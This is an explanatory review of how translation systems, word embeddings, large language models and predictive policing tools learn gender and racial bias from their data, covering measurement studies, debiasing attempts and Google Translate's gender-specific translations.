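# Gender and racial bias learned from data in translation systems and predictive policing

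## How learned systems take on prejudice from their data

Machine translation and predictive policing both use machine learning, in which a program extracts patterns from examples, called training data, instead of following rules written by a programmer. Translation systems learn mostly from sentences and their translations, and crime-prediction tools learn from police records. People wrote those sentences and filed those records, so the data contain their habits of writing and policing as well as grammar and street addresses. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have documented translation systems that render doctors as men and nurses as women, and policing software that directs more patrols to neighbourhoods with more Black and Latino residents.

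The usual word for this is bias, which can mean a systematic error that affects one group more than another, or a disparity between groups. A disparity can exist without any error. If a sentence calls a surgeon "she" and the translation makes her a man, the translation is wrong. A system that makes every plumber a man will be right nearly every time, but its output still treats men and women differently.

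### What the systems learn from

A dedicated translation system trains on parallel text, which is sentences in one language paired with human translations into another. For each pair, the program produces its own translation, compares it with the human one, and adjusts its internal numbers to make the human version more probable. After enough pairs, it can translate sentences that were not in its training data. The program represents each word as a word embedding, a list of numbers learned from the words that appear near it.

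Much translation now runs on large language models, which train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. In *A decade of gender bias in machine translation*, a review of 133 papers, Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues (2025) point out that these models learn mostly from text in single languages, with few or no sentences paired with their translations. A skew in the models' translations can therefore come from news stories or web pages that nobody has translated.

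Crime-prediction tools learn from records that give a date and location, such as a burglary on a particular street at a particular hour. Place-based prediction forecasts where crime will be recorded, to direct patrols. The forecast is usually a map of hot spots, small areas where much crime is recorded or predicted. The National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025) describes an early American tool that used calls for service and the type, time and place of past crimes to mark out squares 500 feet on a side for officers to visit.

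Person-based prediction scores individuals on how likely they are to commit, or fall victim to, a crime. It is much rarer than place-based prediction, according to speakers in the National Academies' *Person-Based Predictive Policing* (2025), and the scoring can be very simple. In Operation LASER, a programme that Los Angeles police have since ended, a person got five points each for a violent crime on their record, a known gang affiliation, an earlier arrest with a handgun and being on parole or probation. That formula produced a list too long to be useful, so the department added one point for every contact with the police. Whether adding up points like this counts as prediction is disputed. David Weisburd, who chaired the planning of the workshop behind the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025), observed that police departments now seldom use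 the phrase "predictive policing", though they still use data to anticipate crime.

Police records contain reported incidents, which members of the public brought to the police, and discovered incidents, which officers observed themselves. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) draws this distinction and notes that software trained on such records forecasts where incidents will be reported or discovered, which may not be where crime happens. The gap may be modest for burglary, since victims have reasons to call the police, but it can be very large for drug possession, since neither buyer nor seller is likely to call.

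### Gender in grammar

Languages differ in how much they require a speaker to reveal about a person's sex. *Participatory Research as a Path to Community-Informed, Gender-Fair Machine Translation* (2023) gives the standard classification. In languages with grammatical gender, such as Spanish, nouns, adjectives, pronouns and articles change form according to gender. English marks gender mainly in pronouns and in a few pairs like "waiter" and "waitress". Finnish and Turkish are genderless, with exceptions that are mostly words for relatives.

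Problems arise when translating from a language that marks gender less to one that marks it more. The Turkish pronoun "o" means both "he" and "she", so a translator turning "o bir doktor" into English ordinarily has to choose between "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor". Singular "they" avoids the choice, but systems have seldom used it. Similarly, "the doctor" must become "el doctor" or "la doctora" in Spanish. Both originals are gender-ambiguous, meaning that they don't indicate whether the person is a man or a woman.

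When a sentence doesn't indicate someone's gender, a human translator would look at the surrounding text or ask. A system that handles one sentence at a time has only the frequencies in its training data to rely on, so it often chooses masculine forms, a tendency known as a masculine default. In February 2025, Savoldi and colleagues ran a pair of Finnish sentences about a doctor and a nurse through DeepL and Google Translate. Both sentences used the gender-neutral pronoun "hän", but the output was "he" for the doctor and "she" for the nurse. A masculine default alone would have produced "he" for both, so the occupations must also have affected the translations.

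### An unequal world, a bad measurement, and the system's own contribution

Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, argued that the phrase "biased data" is too broad to be useful because it groups problems that need different remedies. They distinguished six sources of harm. For translation and policing, three broader categories are enough: the data may accurately record an unequal world, the data may mismeasure the world, or the system may exaggerate what it has learned or feed it back into later data.

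Some of the bias in training data accurately reflects an unequal world. In the United Kingdom, 98% of plumbers and heating engineers were men in 2023, according to official labour statistics cited in *Gender bias in machine learning* (Menis–Mastromichalakis, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2025). Text in which plumbers are men is accurate in that respect, and a translation that follows it is usually accurate too. Most engineers in the text are men for much the same reason. Better data would not change this pattern, so whether a system should reproduce it is a question of values. Suresh and Guttag illustrate this with image search: women ran 5% of the Fortune 500 companies in 2018, but no dataset can settle whether 5% of the pictures for "CEO" should show women. Google decided on a higher share.

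Women made up 58.8% of medical doctors across 28 European countries in 2021. Yet when Menis–Mastromichalakis and colleagues translated "The doctor gave the forceps to the nurse" into French and Greek, Google Translate, DeepL and ChatGPT all produced a male doctor and a female nurse. Lawyers were also translated as male, although most legal professionals in those countries are women. This handful of sample sentences shows that the mismatch occurs, but not how often. It still undercuts the common defence that translation systems merely reflect the workforce. At best, they reflect what people have written about the workforce, which is a poor measure of it because it includes old books and old assumptions as well as news.

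Police records can misrepresent reality more severely. Suppose two districts each have 100 drug offences in a year. Police find 40 in the first district, which they patrol heavily, and 10 in the second, which they patrol lightly. A model trained on these records learns a ratio of four to one, although the true ratio is one to one.

No one could detect the mistake from the records alone, because police would also have logged 40 and 10 offences if the first district had 400, the second had 100, and officers caught one in ten everywhere. The usual accuracy test misses it too. Engineers check the forecasts against a part of the records they held back, but that part has the same four-to-one ratio, so the model passes. More data doesn't correct the error, since another year of the same patrols brings the totals to 80 and 20, which is the same ratio. The bias in this case is an error, and it falls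 on the people who live in the first district.

Suresh and Guttag call this measurement bias and give policing as their main example, with arrests standing in for crime in communities that police watch more closely. They use two imaginary engineers to show why collecting more data can fail to fix bias. The first engineer's smile detector misses too many women's smiles, and she reduces the problem by collecting more photographs of women. The second predicts which job applicants are suitable, using ratings that people gave to past candidates. He collects more women's applications, but nothing improves because the same prejudiced raters score them. Drug records have the same problem as these ratings. In the National Academies' *Key Considerations for Predictive Policing Technologies* (2025), the computer scientist Elissa Redmiles also pointed out that arrest data can include wrongful arrests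 and leaves out every crime for which police arrested nobody.

One response is to use only what victims report. Jerry Ratcliffe, a criminologist who ran a predictive policing experiment in Philadelphia, told the National Academies workshop that he and his colleagues kept arrests and other police-generated variables out of their victimisation algorithm. This would remove the distortion in the two-district example, but the algorithm could predict little about drug offences. It also introduces a different distortion, because some people call the police more readily than others, and a problem that residents never report won't appear in the records, however much it worries them.

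A system can also amplify bias, meaning that its output is more lopsided than the data it learned from. This can happen without any fault in the program. If most engineers in the training text are "he", a system that always picks the most likely pronoun will write "he" for all of them. *How far can bias go?* (2024) compared the occupations of men and women in the training text of OLMo 7B, an openly published language model, with those in the model's own writing. The proportions matched closely, but women's share of every occupation was even smaller in the output than in the training text.

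More recent work suggests that language models can distort gender in more than one direction. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) studied OLMo 3, a later model in the same family, at four points in its training. Its developers had trained it first on raw text, then on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally on tasks with checkable solutions. The researchers prompted each version to write short narratives about workers in 15 occupations, without stating the worker's gender in the prompt, and used a second model to classify the gender of the person in each story. Women became more common in the stories after each additional stage. By the last, the odds of a female character were 3.14 times those of the version trained only on raw text, enough to raise an even chance to about three in four.

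The example answers cannot explain a shift of that size. They contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones, and the people mentioned were mostly men for most of the 15 occupations. Compared with the American workforce, the model's stories now had too many women in all but the most heavily male jobs. Stereotypes persisted despite this general rise, as the jobs that had leaned male or female in the original version still did. So a model that produces more women overall can still rank occupations by gender, and a count of "he" and "she" in the training data is a weak guide to the model's output. The study covers English stories, so it is only suggestive about translation. It also shows that the same output can be lopsided by different amounts when compared with the training text, the workforce or an even split.

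The policing counterpart is a feedback loop, in which a system's decisions shape the data it is next trained on. If the force in the two-district example sends four patrols to the first district for every one to the second, it will keep finding most of its drug offences in the first. Ensign and colleagues proved that, under simple assumptions, this process can keep sending officers back to the same places regardless of the true crime rates. Operation LASER's scoring created such a loop, because each stop added a point to a person's score and a higher score made another stop more likely.

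Ratcliffe answers critics by arguing that police would still make predictions without software. Sergeants have always sent extra officers to places where they expected trouble, on hunches that nobody outside the station could inspect. This is a fair point about whether to use the tools, but it does not correct the four-to-one ratio in the records, which would also have persuaded a sergeant who read them.

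### Why deleting race or sex does not work

A variable such as a postcode can act as a proxy, carrying information about race or sex even when neither is in the data. Many crime-prediction tools have no field for race, and their makers sometimes offer this as proof of fairness, but the tools can still pick up information about race through proxies.

Suppose that 1,000 people live in each of the two districts, 800 Black and 200 white in the first, and the reverse in the second. The model has no data on race and scores each district by its number of recorded offences, 40 in the first and 10 in the second. The average score is then 34 for Black residents (800 people at 40 and 200 at 10) and 16 for white residents. Removing race from the data does not remove this gap, because district is correlated with race.

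The numbers in this example are invented, but the mechanism is common. Rashida Richardson, a legal scholar, told the National Academies workshop that centuries of segregation have tied race to place so tightly in the United States that most data about location can act as a proxy for race. Removing location as well as race would leave a place-based tool with nothing to forecast. Location is also informative in its own right. In Philadelphia, Ratcliffe found that for two weeks after a shooting, another one within 400 feet was 33% more likely than expected. Barocas (2019), in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, calls this problem "redundant encodings". Useful variables are often correlated with race or sex, and there is no obvious point at which the correlation becomes too strong to tolerate, or the variable relevant enough to excuse it, so someone has to make a judgment that statistics alone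 cannot settle.

Translation is an even clearer example because information about sex can already be missing from the input. The Turkish sentence "o bir doktor" doesn't indicate the doctor's sex, but the English output uses "he". The system could only have derived that pronoun from the word for doctor and what people have previously written about doctors.

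## Word associations learned from web and news text

Researchers first measured associations like the one between "doctor" and "he" in word embeddings. In this section, bias means that some words lie closer to one group's names or pronouns than to another's. Only some of these disparities accurately reflect the workforce.

### From neighbouring words to numbers

To build an embedding, a program first gives every word in its vocabulary a list of random numbers, typically 300. It then works through a large body of text a few words at a time. When two words appear near each other, it adjusts their numbers so that each better predicts the other, and it pushes apart pairs picked at random. After billions of adjustments, words that appear in similar contexts have similar lists. "Nurse" and "surgeon" both appear near "hospital" and "patient", so their lists end up similar even if the two words rarely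 appear in the same sentence. Word2vec works roughly this way. GloVe, the other method in the studies below, fits the numbers to counts of how often words occur near each other.

Each word's list of numbers gives the coordinates of an arrow. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two arrows by multiplying their matching numbers, adding up the products, and dividing by the lengths of both arrows. The result is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. If each list had only two numbers, "she" might be at (0.6, 0.8), "he" at (−0.6, 0.8) and "nurse" at (0.28, 0.96). These arrows all have length 1, so the division changes nothing. The cosine of "nurse" with "she" is 0.28 × 0.6 + 0.96 × 0.8, or about 0.94, and with "he" it is 0.60.

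Counting which words occur together would capture gender associations less accurately than a word embedding does. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, point out that "male nurse" is several times more common in text than "female nurse", presumably because writers mention a nurse's sex mainly when they find it surprising. A count of such phrases would associate nursing with men. An embedding draws on all of a word's neighbours, and it puts "nurse" closer to "female".

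### Analogies, and why they are weak evidence

Bolukbasi and colleagues studied a word2vec embedding, which represents each word as a list of numbers, trained on Google News articles. They thought it might show little gender bias because professional journalists had written many of the articles. Embeddings were already known for solving analogies by arithmetic. For example, subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gives a result whose nearest word is "queen". When the researchers started from "computer programmer" instead of "king", the same arithmetic led to "homemaker".

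The researchers also searched systematically for word pairs whose vectors differed in nearly the same direction as those of "she" and "he", keeping only pairs with fairly similar meanings. Ten American crowd workers then judged each of the top 150 pairs. For 29 pairs (19%), including sewing–carpentry and nurse–surgeon, at least five of the ten saw a gender stereotype. The workers found 72 pairs appropriate, such as queen–king.

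The well-known analogies are flawed because the usual software excludes the words in the question from the possible answers. For "man is to doctor as woman is to what?", the software cannot return "doctor". Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, removed this restriction on the Google News embedding. The answer to "man is to computer programmer as woman is to what?" was then "computer programmer", and the answer to "he is to doctor as she is to what?" changed from "nurse" to "doctor".

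When the arithmetic is allowed to return a word from the question, it also gives "man is to king as woman is to king", and its accuracy on a standard set of analogies with known answers falls from 74% to 21%. It tends to return a word from the question whether or not a stereotype is involved, so neither "homemaker" nor "computer programmer" is much evidence about whether the embedding is biased.

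Analogies also leave researchers a lot of room to pick the results they expect. Manzini and colleagues titled a 2019 paper *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police*, but they had accidentally entered the query backwards. Nissim and colleagues showed, and Manzini's team confirmed, that the embedding had produced "Caucasian is to criminal as black is to police". Manzini's team had picked their example from the top few answers, and would presumably have found one whichever way they entered the query.

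This problem affects the systematic search for she–he pairs less, because nobody chose "doctor" in advance. But the search also cannot pair a word with itself, and its output depends on arbitrary settings. When Nissim and colleagues varied the vocabulary size and how close in meaning paired words had to be, the answers for "doctor" included "doctors", "nurse", "midwife" and "gynecologist".

The evidence that doesn't rely on analogies still stands. Bolukbasi and colleagues also measured where each occupation lay between "she" and "he". "Homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" were at the "she" extreme, and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" were at the "he" extreme. These positions correlated only moderately (0.51) with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each job was, but more strongly (0.81) with the positions in a GloVe embedding trained on web pages. Nissim and colleagues accept that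 embeddings contain human biases, but recommend showing this without analogies.

### The association test

*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), published in *Science* in 2017, introduced the most influential of those other ways. Caliskan and colleagues adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people sort words into categories. Most people are faster when flowers share a response key with pleasant words than when insects do. The researchers replaced reaction times with cosine similarities between word vectors, using a GloVe embedding trained on 840 billion words of web text.

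The test needs two sets of target words, such as two groups of names, and two sets of attribute words, such as pleasant and unpleasant ones. Each target word w gets an association score:

s(w) = average cosine of w with the pleasant words − average cosine of w with the unpleasant words

The effect size then compares the two groups of names, X and Y:

effect size = (average s in X − average s in Y) ÷ standard deviation of s over all the names

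In an invented example, two European-American names score 0.10 and 0.04, and two African-American names score 0.02 and −0.04. The group averages are 0.07 and −0.01, so the gap is 0.08. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation of the four scores, 0.05, gives an effect size of 1.6, where the maximum is 2. To test whether a gap could be due to chance, the researchers shuffled the words between sets and calculated how often a random split would produce a gap at least as large.

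In a test with real names, Caliskan and colleagues found that European-American names were closer to pleasant words and African-American names closer to unpleasant ones, with an effect size of 1.41. They repeated the test with names from a 2004 field experiment in which American employers more often called back applicants with white-sounding names. The effect size was 1.50 with those names, or 1.28 with a different list of pleasant and unpleasant words. The embedding also linked men's names with careers and women's with family, with an effect size of 1.81.

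A high effect size means that the two groups of words separate cleanly, though the distance between them may be small. If every score in the four-name example were ten times smaller, the effect size would still be 1.6, because the gap and the standard deviation would shrink together. The figure of 1.81 is also not comparable with the 0.72 that psychologists found when they gave people the career–family test, because the first describes variation among words and the second describes variation among people. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) notes that such studies usually rely on short word lists and often have no neutral words for comparison. The career–family test used eight words in each set. Still, Caliskan and colleagues also found large effects on all their tests in the Google News embedding, so the results are not limited to one collection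 of text.

A small difference in word associations can also affect a decision. Caliskan and colleagues describe a crude program that rates film reviews by adding up how pleasant each word is. Replacing a European-American actor's name with an African-American one would lower the rating, even though the review's opinion stayed the same.

### When the association is accurate

Caliskan and colleagues also measured how much closer the names of 50 occupations lay in the embedding to female words like "woman" and "her" than to male ones. These scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women in each job in the United States in 2015. They also almost perfectly predicted which pronoun Google Translate used for each job when translating from Turkish.

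So text can reflect women's share of different jobs fairly well even when nobody wrote it to describe employment. This is compatible with the earlier example of European doctors, most of whom are women even though translation systems make them men. A correlation of 0.90 across 50 jobs leaves plenty of room for a few to be badly out of line. It also measures only whether the association rises with the share of women, so it would still be 0.90 if every job in the embedding leaned more male than it should by the same amount. Writers also don't mention things in proportion to how common they are. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* gives the example of heads, which people mention far more often than kidneys, although most people have one head and two kidneys.

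Even when the statistic is accurate, applying it to one person can be unfair. Bolukbasi and colleagues imagine a search for computer science doctoral students at Carnegie Mellon University, where the student pages are nearly identical apart from the names. A search engine that uses the embedding could rank John's page above Mary's because the embedding places "computer programmer" closer to "John" than to "Mary". Their pages already show that both are students there, so the share of men in programming adds no useful information. The ranking makes Mary harder to find, and if employers use the search engine, it helps keep the share of women in programming low.

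The same association would help a historian estimate from old job advertisements how many women worked in each trade, so Caliskan and colleagues argue that whether to correct an association depends on the application. They were sceptical of removing it from the embedding, because this leaves a system with a less accurate picture of the world without controlling what the system does. Bolukbasi and colleagues preferred to err on the side of neutrality, because systems built on embeddings might amplify stereotypes. The disagreement matters less because the removal did not work.

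### Subtracting the gender direction

The proposed fix starts from ten pairs of words such as she–he, woman–man and daughter–son. Subtracting one word in each pair from the other gives ten arrows, and the program finds the single direction that they most nearly share, called the gender direction. It then removes that direction from every word that ought to be neutral:

new w = w − (w · g) g, rescaled to length 1

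Here g is an arrow of length 1 along the gender direction, and w · g is how far the word extends along it. In the two-number example, "she" minus "he" is (1.2, 0), so gender lies entirely in the first number. Setting that number to zero turns "nurse" from (0.28, 0.96) into (0, 0.96), which becomes (0, 1) when rescaled to length 1. "Nurse" now has a cosine of 0.80 with both "she" and "he".

Words like "queen" and "father" need to keep their gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues picked 218 such words by hand, using dictionary definitions, and trained a classifier on them that extended the list to 6,449. A further step adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that a neutral word like "babysit" would be equally close to both. After these changes, crowd workers saw stereotypes in 6% of the top 150 pairs, down from 19%, and the embedding did about as well as before on standard tests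 of word meaning.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that much of the gender bias remained after this fix. They took the 500 words that had leaned most female before the fix and the 500 that had leaned most male, and had a program sort the corrected versions into two clusters without the original labels. The clusters matched the original lean for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the fix. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 corrected words and tested it on 4,000 others. It identified the original lean 88.9% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. The classifier was even more accurate, at 96.5%, on words from a second method, which tried to confine gender to one number during training and then discarded that number.

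The reason is that subtraction moves "nurse" away from "she" but hardly changes its distance from "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", because those words move in the same way. The words stay grouped together, and membership of the group is a proxy for gender, much as a postcode can be for race. Bolukbasi and colleagues had noticed this indirect bias, and reported that "receptionist" was much closer to "softball" than to "football". Their evidence that the fix reduced this bias was a few examples like this one.

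Some of the associations that Gonen and Goldberg recovered are not prejudice. Their most male words included "teammates" and "knee surgery", their most female words included "breastfeeding" and "diets", and a program that separated sport from family and fashion would probably score well too. But the difference hardly matters for a hiring program. If past employers preferred men, a program trained on their decisions could learn to score the words in men's CVs higher, and the corrected embedding would still help it extend that preference to words that were not in its training data.

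### Association tests on large language models

Word2vec and GloVe give each word one fixed list of numbers, while a large language model computes new numbers for a word each time it appears, based on the rest of the text. Companies also keep the internal numbers of many commercial models secret. For both reasons, researchers now test what the models write.

In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (2025), Bai, Wang and colleagues gave eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, lists of words and instructed them to write one of two names or group labels after each. To score bias, they added the shares of the two sets of words that received the stereotypical label and subtracted 1, so a complete stereotype scores 1 and an even split 0. In one run, GPT-4 wrote "girl" after five of seven humanities subjects and "boy" after five of seven sciences, scoring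 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. The models showed bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes. GPT-4 wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words on one list and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones, although on an existing test of open prejudice it had correctly answered 98% of the time that there was not enough information.

The extreme scores should be discounted somewhat. "Black" and "white" are also colours, and have long been used in phrases that have nothing to do with people. Bai and colleagues found a smaller bias when they used African and Arab names, and none with Asian and Hispanic names. The instructions also don't allow the answer "neither", so a model that always writes the more likely label will turn a slight preference into a perfect score.

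Bai and colleagues also looked for effects on decisions. They had GPT-4 write profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then suggest which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. It tended to give Ben the management workshop. Such decisions were less biased than the word associations, and the bias seems to depend partly on comparing two people. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier version of the study, found that GPT-4 said yes 91% of the time when asked only whether a female student should study science. It also found that a one-point rise in the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7. However, GPT-4 did both tasks in one prompt, so its word choices may have influenced its decisions.

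Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) found in *Aligned but Blind* that training models to avoid offensive output increased their bias on word-association tasks. They attribute this to the models becoming less likely to treat race as relevant. If a model does not interpret "black" as a racial term, the word does not trigger the caution it learned in training.

Newer models can write out intermediate steps before answering, and for some of them this helps a great deal. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, ran the same test on 15 stereotypes, 50 times each, with and without this reasoning. The average scores were:

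| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (without), o3 (with) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The OpenAI row compares two different models, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference. The Claude row is better evidence because it compares the same model with and without reasoning. Across the models, the largest reduction was in the well-known stereotype linking "black" with guilt, followed by the equally well-known one linking men with careers. Apsel and Jones then tested neutral words that usually appear near good or bad ones, such as "restore" and "cause", and found no similar reduction with reasoning. This suggests that the models still contain the learned associations, and that reasoning leads some models to override those they identify as prejudice.

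Other work from 2026 also finds the old patterns. In *The Illusion of Debiasing*, GPT-4o-mini paired "black" with all eight phrases about guilt, such as "caught in the act", and "white" with all eight about innocence. Having models adopt personas shifted the bias without reducing it. In *Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health*, nine models predicted people's gender from information about their social circumstances, after the researchers had neutralised the gendered wording. Most of the models associated homemakers with women and agricultural workers with men. Both associations have some basis in fact, but the models applied them to individuals.

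The most recent models in these studies are Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, both from late 2025. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) tested whether models pair Straattaal words with names according to ethnicity. Straattaal is a street language that young people of many backgrounds speak in Dutch cities. Claude scored 0.87 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.80, while the smaller GPT-5-mini scored 0.55 and Qwen3-30B showed very little bias. Bai and colleagues had also found more bias in larger models. As with the occupation words, part of the Dutch result may be accurate knowledge of who speaks Straattaal. But the larger models' scores rose almost to 1 when the researchers stated the ethnic background of the names outright, which might have been expected to make the models more careful.

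## Google Translate and sentences that do not give a gender

For years, Google Translate turned the Turkish sentence "o bir doktor" into "he is a doctor", and the same sentence about a nurse into "she is a nurse". Google acknowledged this in *Providing Gender-Specific Translations in Google Translate* (Johnson, 2018), a post on its research blog. It explained in *Reducing gender bias in Google Translate* (Kuczmarski, 2018) that the system had learned from hundreds of millions of translated examples on the web and offered only one translation per query. The system also tended to give a masculine translation for "strong" and a feminine one for "beautiful".

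Neither translation is a mistake by itself, because "o" covers both sexes. In this section, bias therefore means a disparity across many such sentences, in which one gender gets most of the pronouns or most of the prestigious jobs.

### Twelve languages and 1,019 jobs

In *Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (2018), Prates, Avelar and Lamb measured the disparity in April 2018. They put each of 1,019 occupations from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics into a sentence meaning "he or she is a …" in Malay, Estonian, Finnish, Hungarian, Armenian, Bengali, Japanese, Turkish, Yoruba, Basque, Swahili and Chinese. They entered the Chinese in Latin letters, in which "he" and "she" are spelled the same. Then they translated every sentence into English with Google Translate and counted the pronouns.

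Male pronouns appeared in 58.9% of the translations, female ones in 11.8% and neutral ones in 15.9%. In the rest, the researchers' program found no pronoun. Male pronouns appeared in 88.4% of translations from Malay. Female pronouns appeared in 34.4% of those from Finnish and in none from Japanese. Translations from Turkish had male pronouns in 62.8% of cases, female ones in 2.7% and neutral ones in 18.7%. Turkish "o" can also mean "it", which may account for some of the neutral pronouns.

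Prates and colleagues held that a translation system may reflect inequality in the workforce but should not exaggerate it. Women made up 35.9% of workers in the average occupation on the list, about three times the 11.8% share of female pronouns in the translations. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because the 11.8% is a share of all translations, including those with a neutral pronoun or none. Among translations that used "he" or "she", 16.6% used "she", which is still less than half of 35.9%.

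| Job category | Women in US workforce | Female pronouns | Male pronouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare support | 87.1% | 25.0% | 43.8% |
| Education, training and library | 73.0% | 23.5% | 53.0% |
| Management | 39.8% | 11.2% | 66.7% |
| Computing and mathematics | 25.5% | 4.2% | 66.1% |
| Architecture and engineering | 16.2% | 2.3% | 72.7% |

Prates and colleagues reported no correlation between women's share of a job and its share of female pronouns, but in their own averages for all 22 job categories, the correlation is about 0.75. This agrees better with the earlier finding by Caliskan and colleagues that the pronouns in Google's translations from Turkish tracked the gender associations of jobs in a word embedding. Google Translate put the categories in roughly the right order by women's share, but shifted all of them towards men, so that "he" outnumbered "she" even in healthcare support.

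The study's comparison is imprecise because it sets sentences in 12 languages against the workforce of one country, and for occupations with fewer than 50,000 workers it uses the average for the whole category. Some of the sentences also weren't gender-neutral. The Hungarian word for nurse in the paper's main example, "ápolónő", ends in "nő", which means "woman", so "she" was the correct translation. Words like this would have raised the female share, so the imbalance in neutral sentences was probably somewhat larger than in the totals.

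The researchers also tried 21 adjectives. Google Translate used more female pronouns than male ones for "shy" and no female pronouns for "guilty". With only about a dozen translations per adjective, this is only weak evidence that the pattern extends beyond jobs.

### How 70% becomes 100%

Part of the disparity can arise even if a system learns the proportions in its data perfectly. Suppose a job appears in 100 training sentences, 70 with "he" and 30 with "she", and nothing else in the sentences indicates which to use. The system learns that "he" has a probability of 0.7. When it has to produce one translation, it chooses the most likely form, so it outputs "he" every time. This last step alone amplifies the masculine share from 70% in the data to 100% in the output.

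Engineers have a good reason to build systems this way. On 100 new sentences with the same proportions, 70 "he" and 30 "she", a system that always writes "he" will match the human translation 70 times. A system that picked pronouns at random in those proportions would match only 58 times on average (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58). The system that always writes "he" makes 30 errors, all of them using "he" for a woman. The random system makes 42, of which 21 use "he" for a woman and 21 use "she" for a man.

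Amplification doesn't necessarily favour men overall. If three equally common jobs are masculine in 90%, 70% and 40% of training examples, the average is 67%. A system that always picks the most likely form will make the first two jobs entirely masculine and the third entirely feminine. Its output is still 67% masculine, so counting pronouns across all three jobs would not reveal the change.

This arithmetic explains the translations for "doctor" and "nurse" better than those for healthcare support jobs. If the training text had matched the workforce, a system that picked the most likely pronoun would have produced "she" for nearly every job in a category that is 87% women. Either the text mentioned a far higher share of men than the workforce has, or something else in the system favoured "he". Prates and colleagues wrote that the strength of the masculine default still lacked a clear justification.

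### Two translations instead of one

In December 2018, three months after Prates and colleagues posted their paper, Google began to show both a feminine and a masculine translation for some queries. Google cited no study in its announcement, so the researchers could not tell whether they had influenced the decision. Showing both forms avoids the problem in the previous example because the system does not have to pick one gender.

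For single words, such as "surgeon", Google added gender labels to its dictionary and showed both forms when translating from English into French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish. Whole sentences were harder, and the company started with Turkish into English. Johnson describes three steps:

1. A classifier decides whether the Turkish sentence is gender-neutral. A list of pronouns would not be enough, because Turkish often leaves them out: "Biliyor mu?" can mean "Does she know?" or "Does he know?" Google trained the classifier on thousands of sentences that people had rated.
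2. If the sentence is neutral, the system translates it three times: once with a marker requesting a feminine version, once with a marker requesting a masculine one, and once with no marker.
3. A final check confirms that the two gendered versions have the right genders and are otherwise identical. If not, the user sees only the default translation.

According to Google, the model produced the requested gender 99% of the time, but the final check rejected many good pairs. The training examples for the two genders were different, so the translations could differ in ways unrelated to gender. If one version had "really" where the other had "actually", the system discarded both. It showed two translations for only about 60% of the queries that should have had them. Google estimated that about 10% of Turkish queries were ambiguous, so roughly 40 in every 1,000 still got the old default.

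Google used the same method for English into Spanish, but it did not extend easily to more languages, partly because each one needed its own classifier and many rated sentences. *A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate* (Johnson, 2020) describes the replacement, which translates each sentence once. If the English translation gives a gender to a neutral sentence, a second program rewrites the translation with the other gender, and a check confirms that nothing else has changed. Because the second version starts as a copy of the first, words such as "really" stay the same in both.

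The rewriting program needed millions of pairs of English sentences that differed only in gender, and no such collection existed. Google made one by swapping pronouns in ordinary English text. Some swaps are ambiguous, since "her" can become "him" ("I saw her") or "his" ("her car"), so Google used a language model to select the more natural result.

Google reported that the program produced the requested gender 99% of the time, and that the system was right to show two translations in 97% of the cases where it did so. Google also introduced a measure called bias reduction, the percentage fall in how often the system picks a gender that the original didn't specify. A fall from 90% of sentences to 45% would be a reduction of 50%. For Turkish, the reduction rose from 60% under the old method to 95% under the new one. It was at least 90% for Finnish, Hungarian and Persian, which Google added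 at the same time.

These are large improvements, but they are the company's own figures, and the post does not describe the sentences they are based on. The measure also treats "he" for a doctor and "she" for a doctor as equally biased, so it can't show whether the sentences that still get one translation use the masculine more often than the feminine.

### Where users still get one translation

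Google's current help page describes much the same feature. Users can get feminine and masculine translations for single words in several languages, and for short phrases and sentences in fewer. The two versions appear in alphabetical order of their labels, so in English the feminine one comes first. The page says more languages will be added but doesn't list the current ones. Google's two research posts describe sentence-level support for translating Turkish, Finnish, Hungarian and Persian into English, and English into Spanish. Only three of the 12 languages that Prates and colleagues tested are on that list.

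Longer passages are harder to translate this way. In 2020 Google planned to extend the feature to whole documents, but according to the help page, it still works only on short text. One difficulty is that the number of possible translations doubles with each person of unknown gender, so a paragraph about three such people has eight versions, and users have to find the one they want. Each person's gender also has to stay the same from one sentence to the next.

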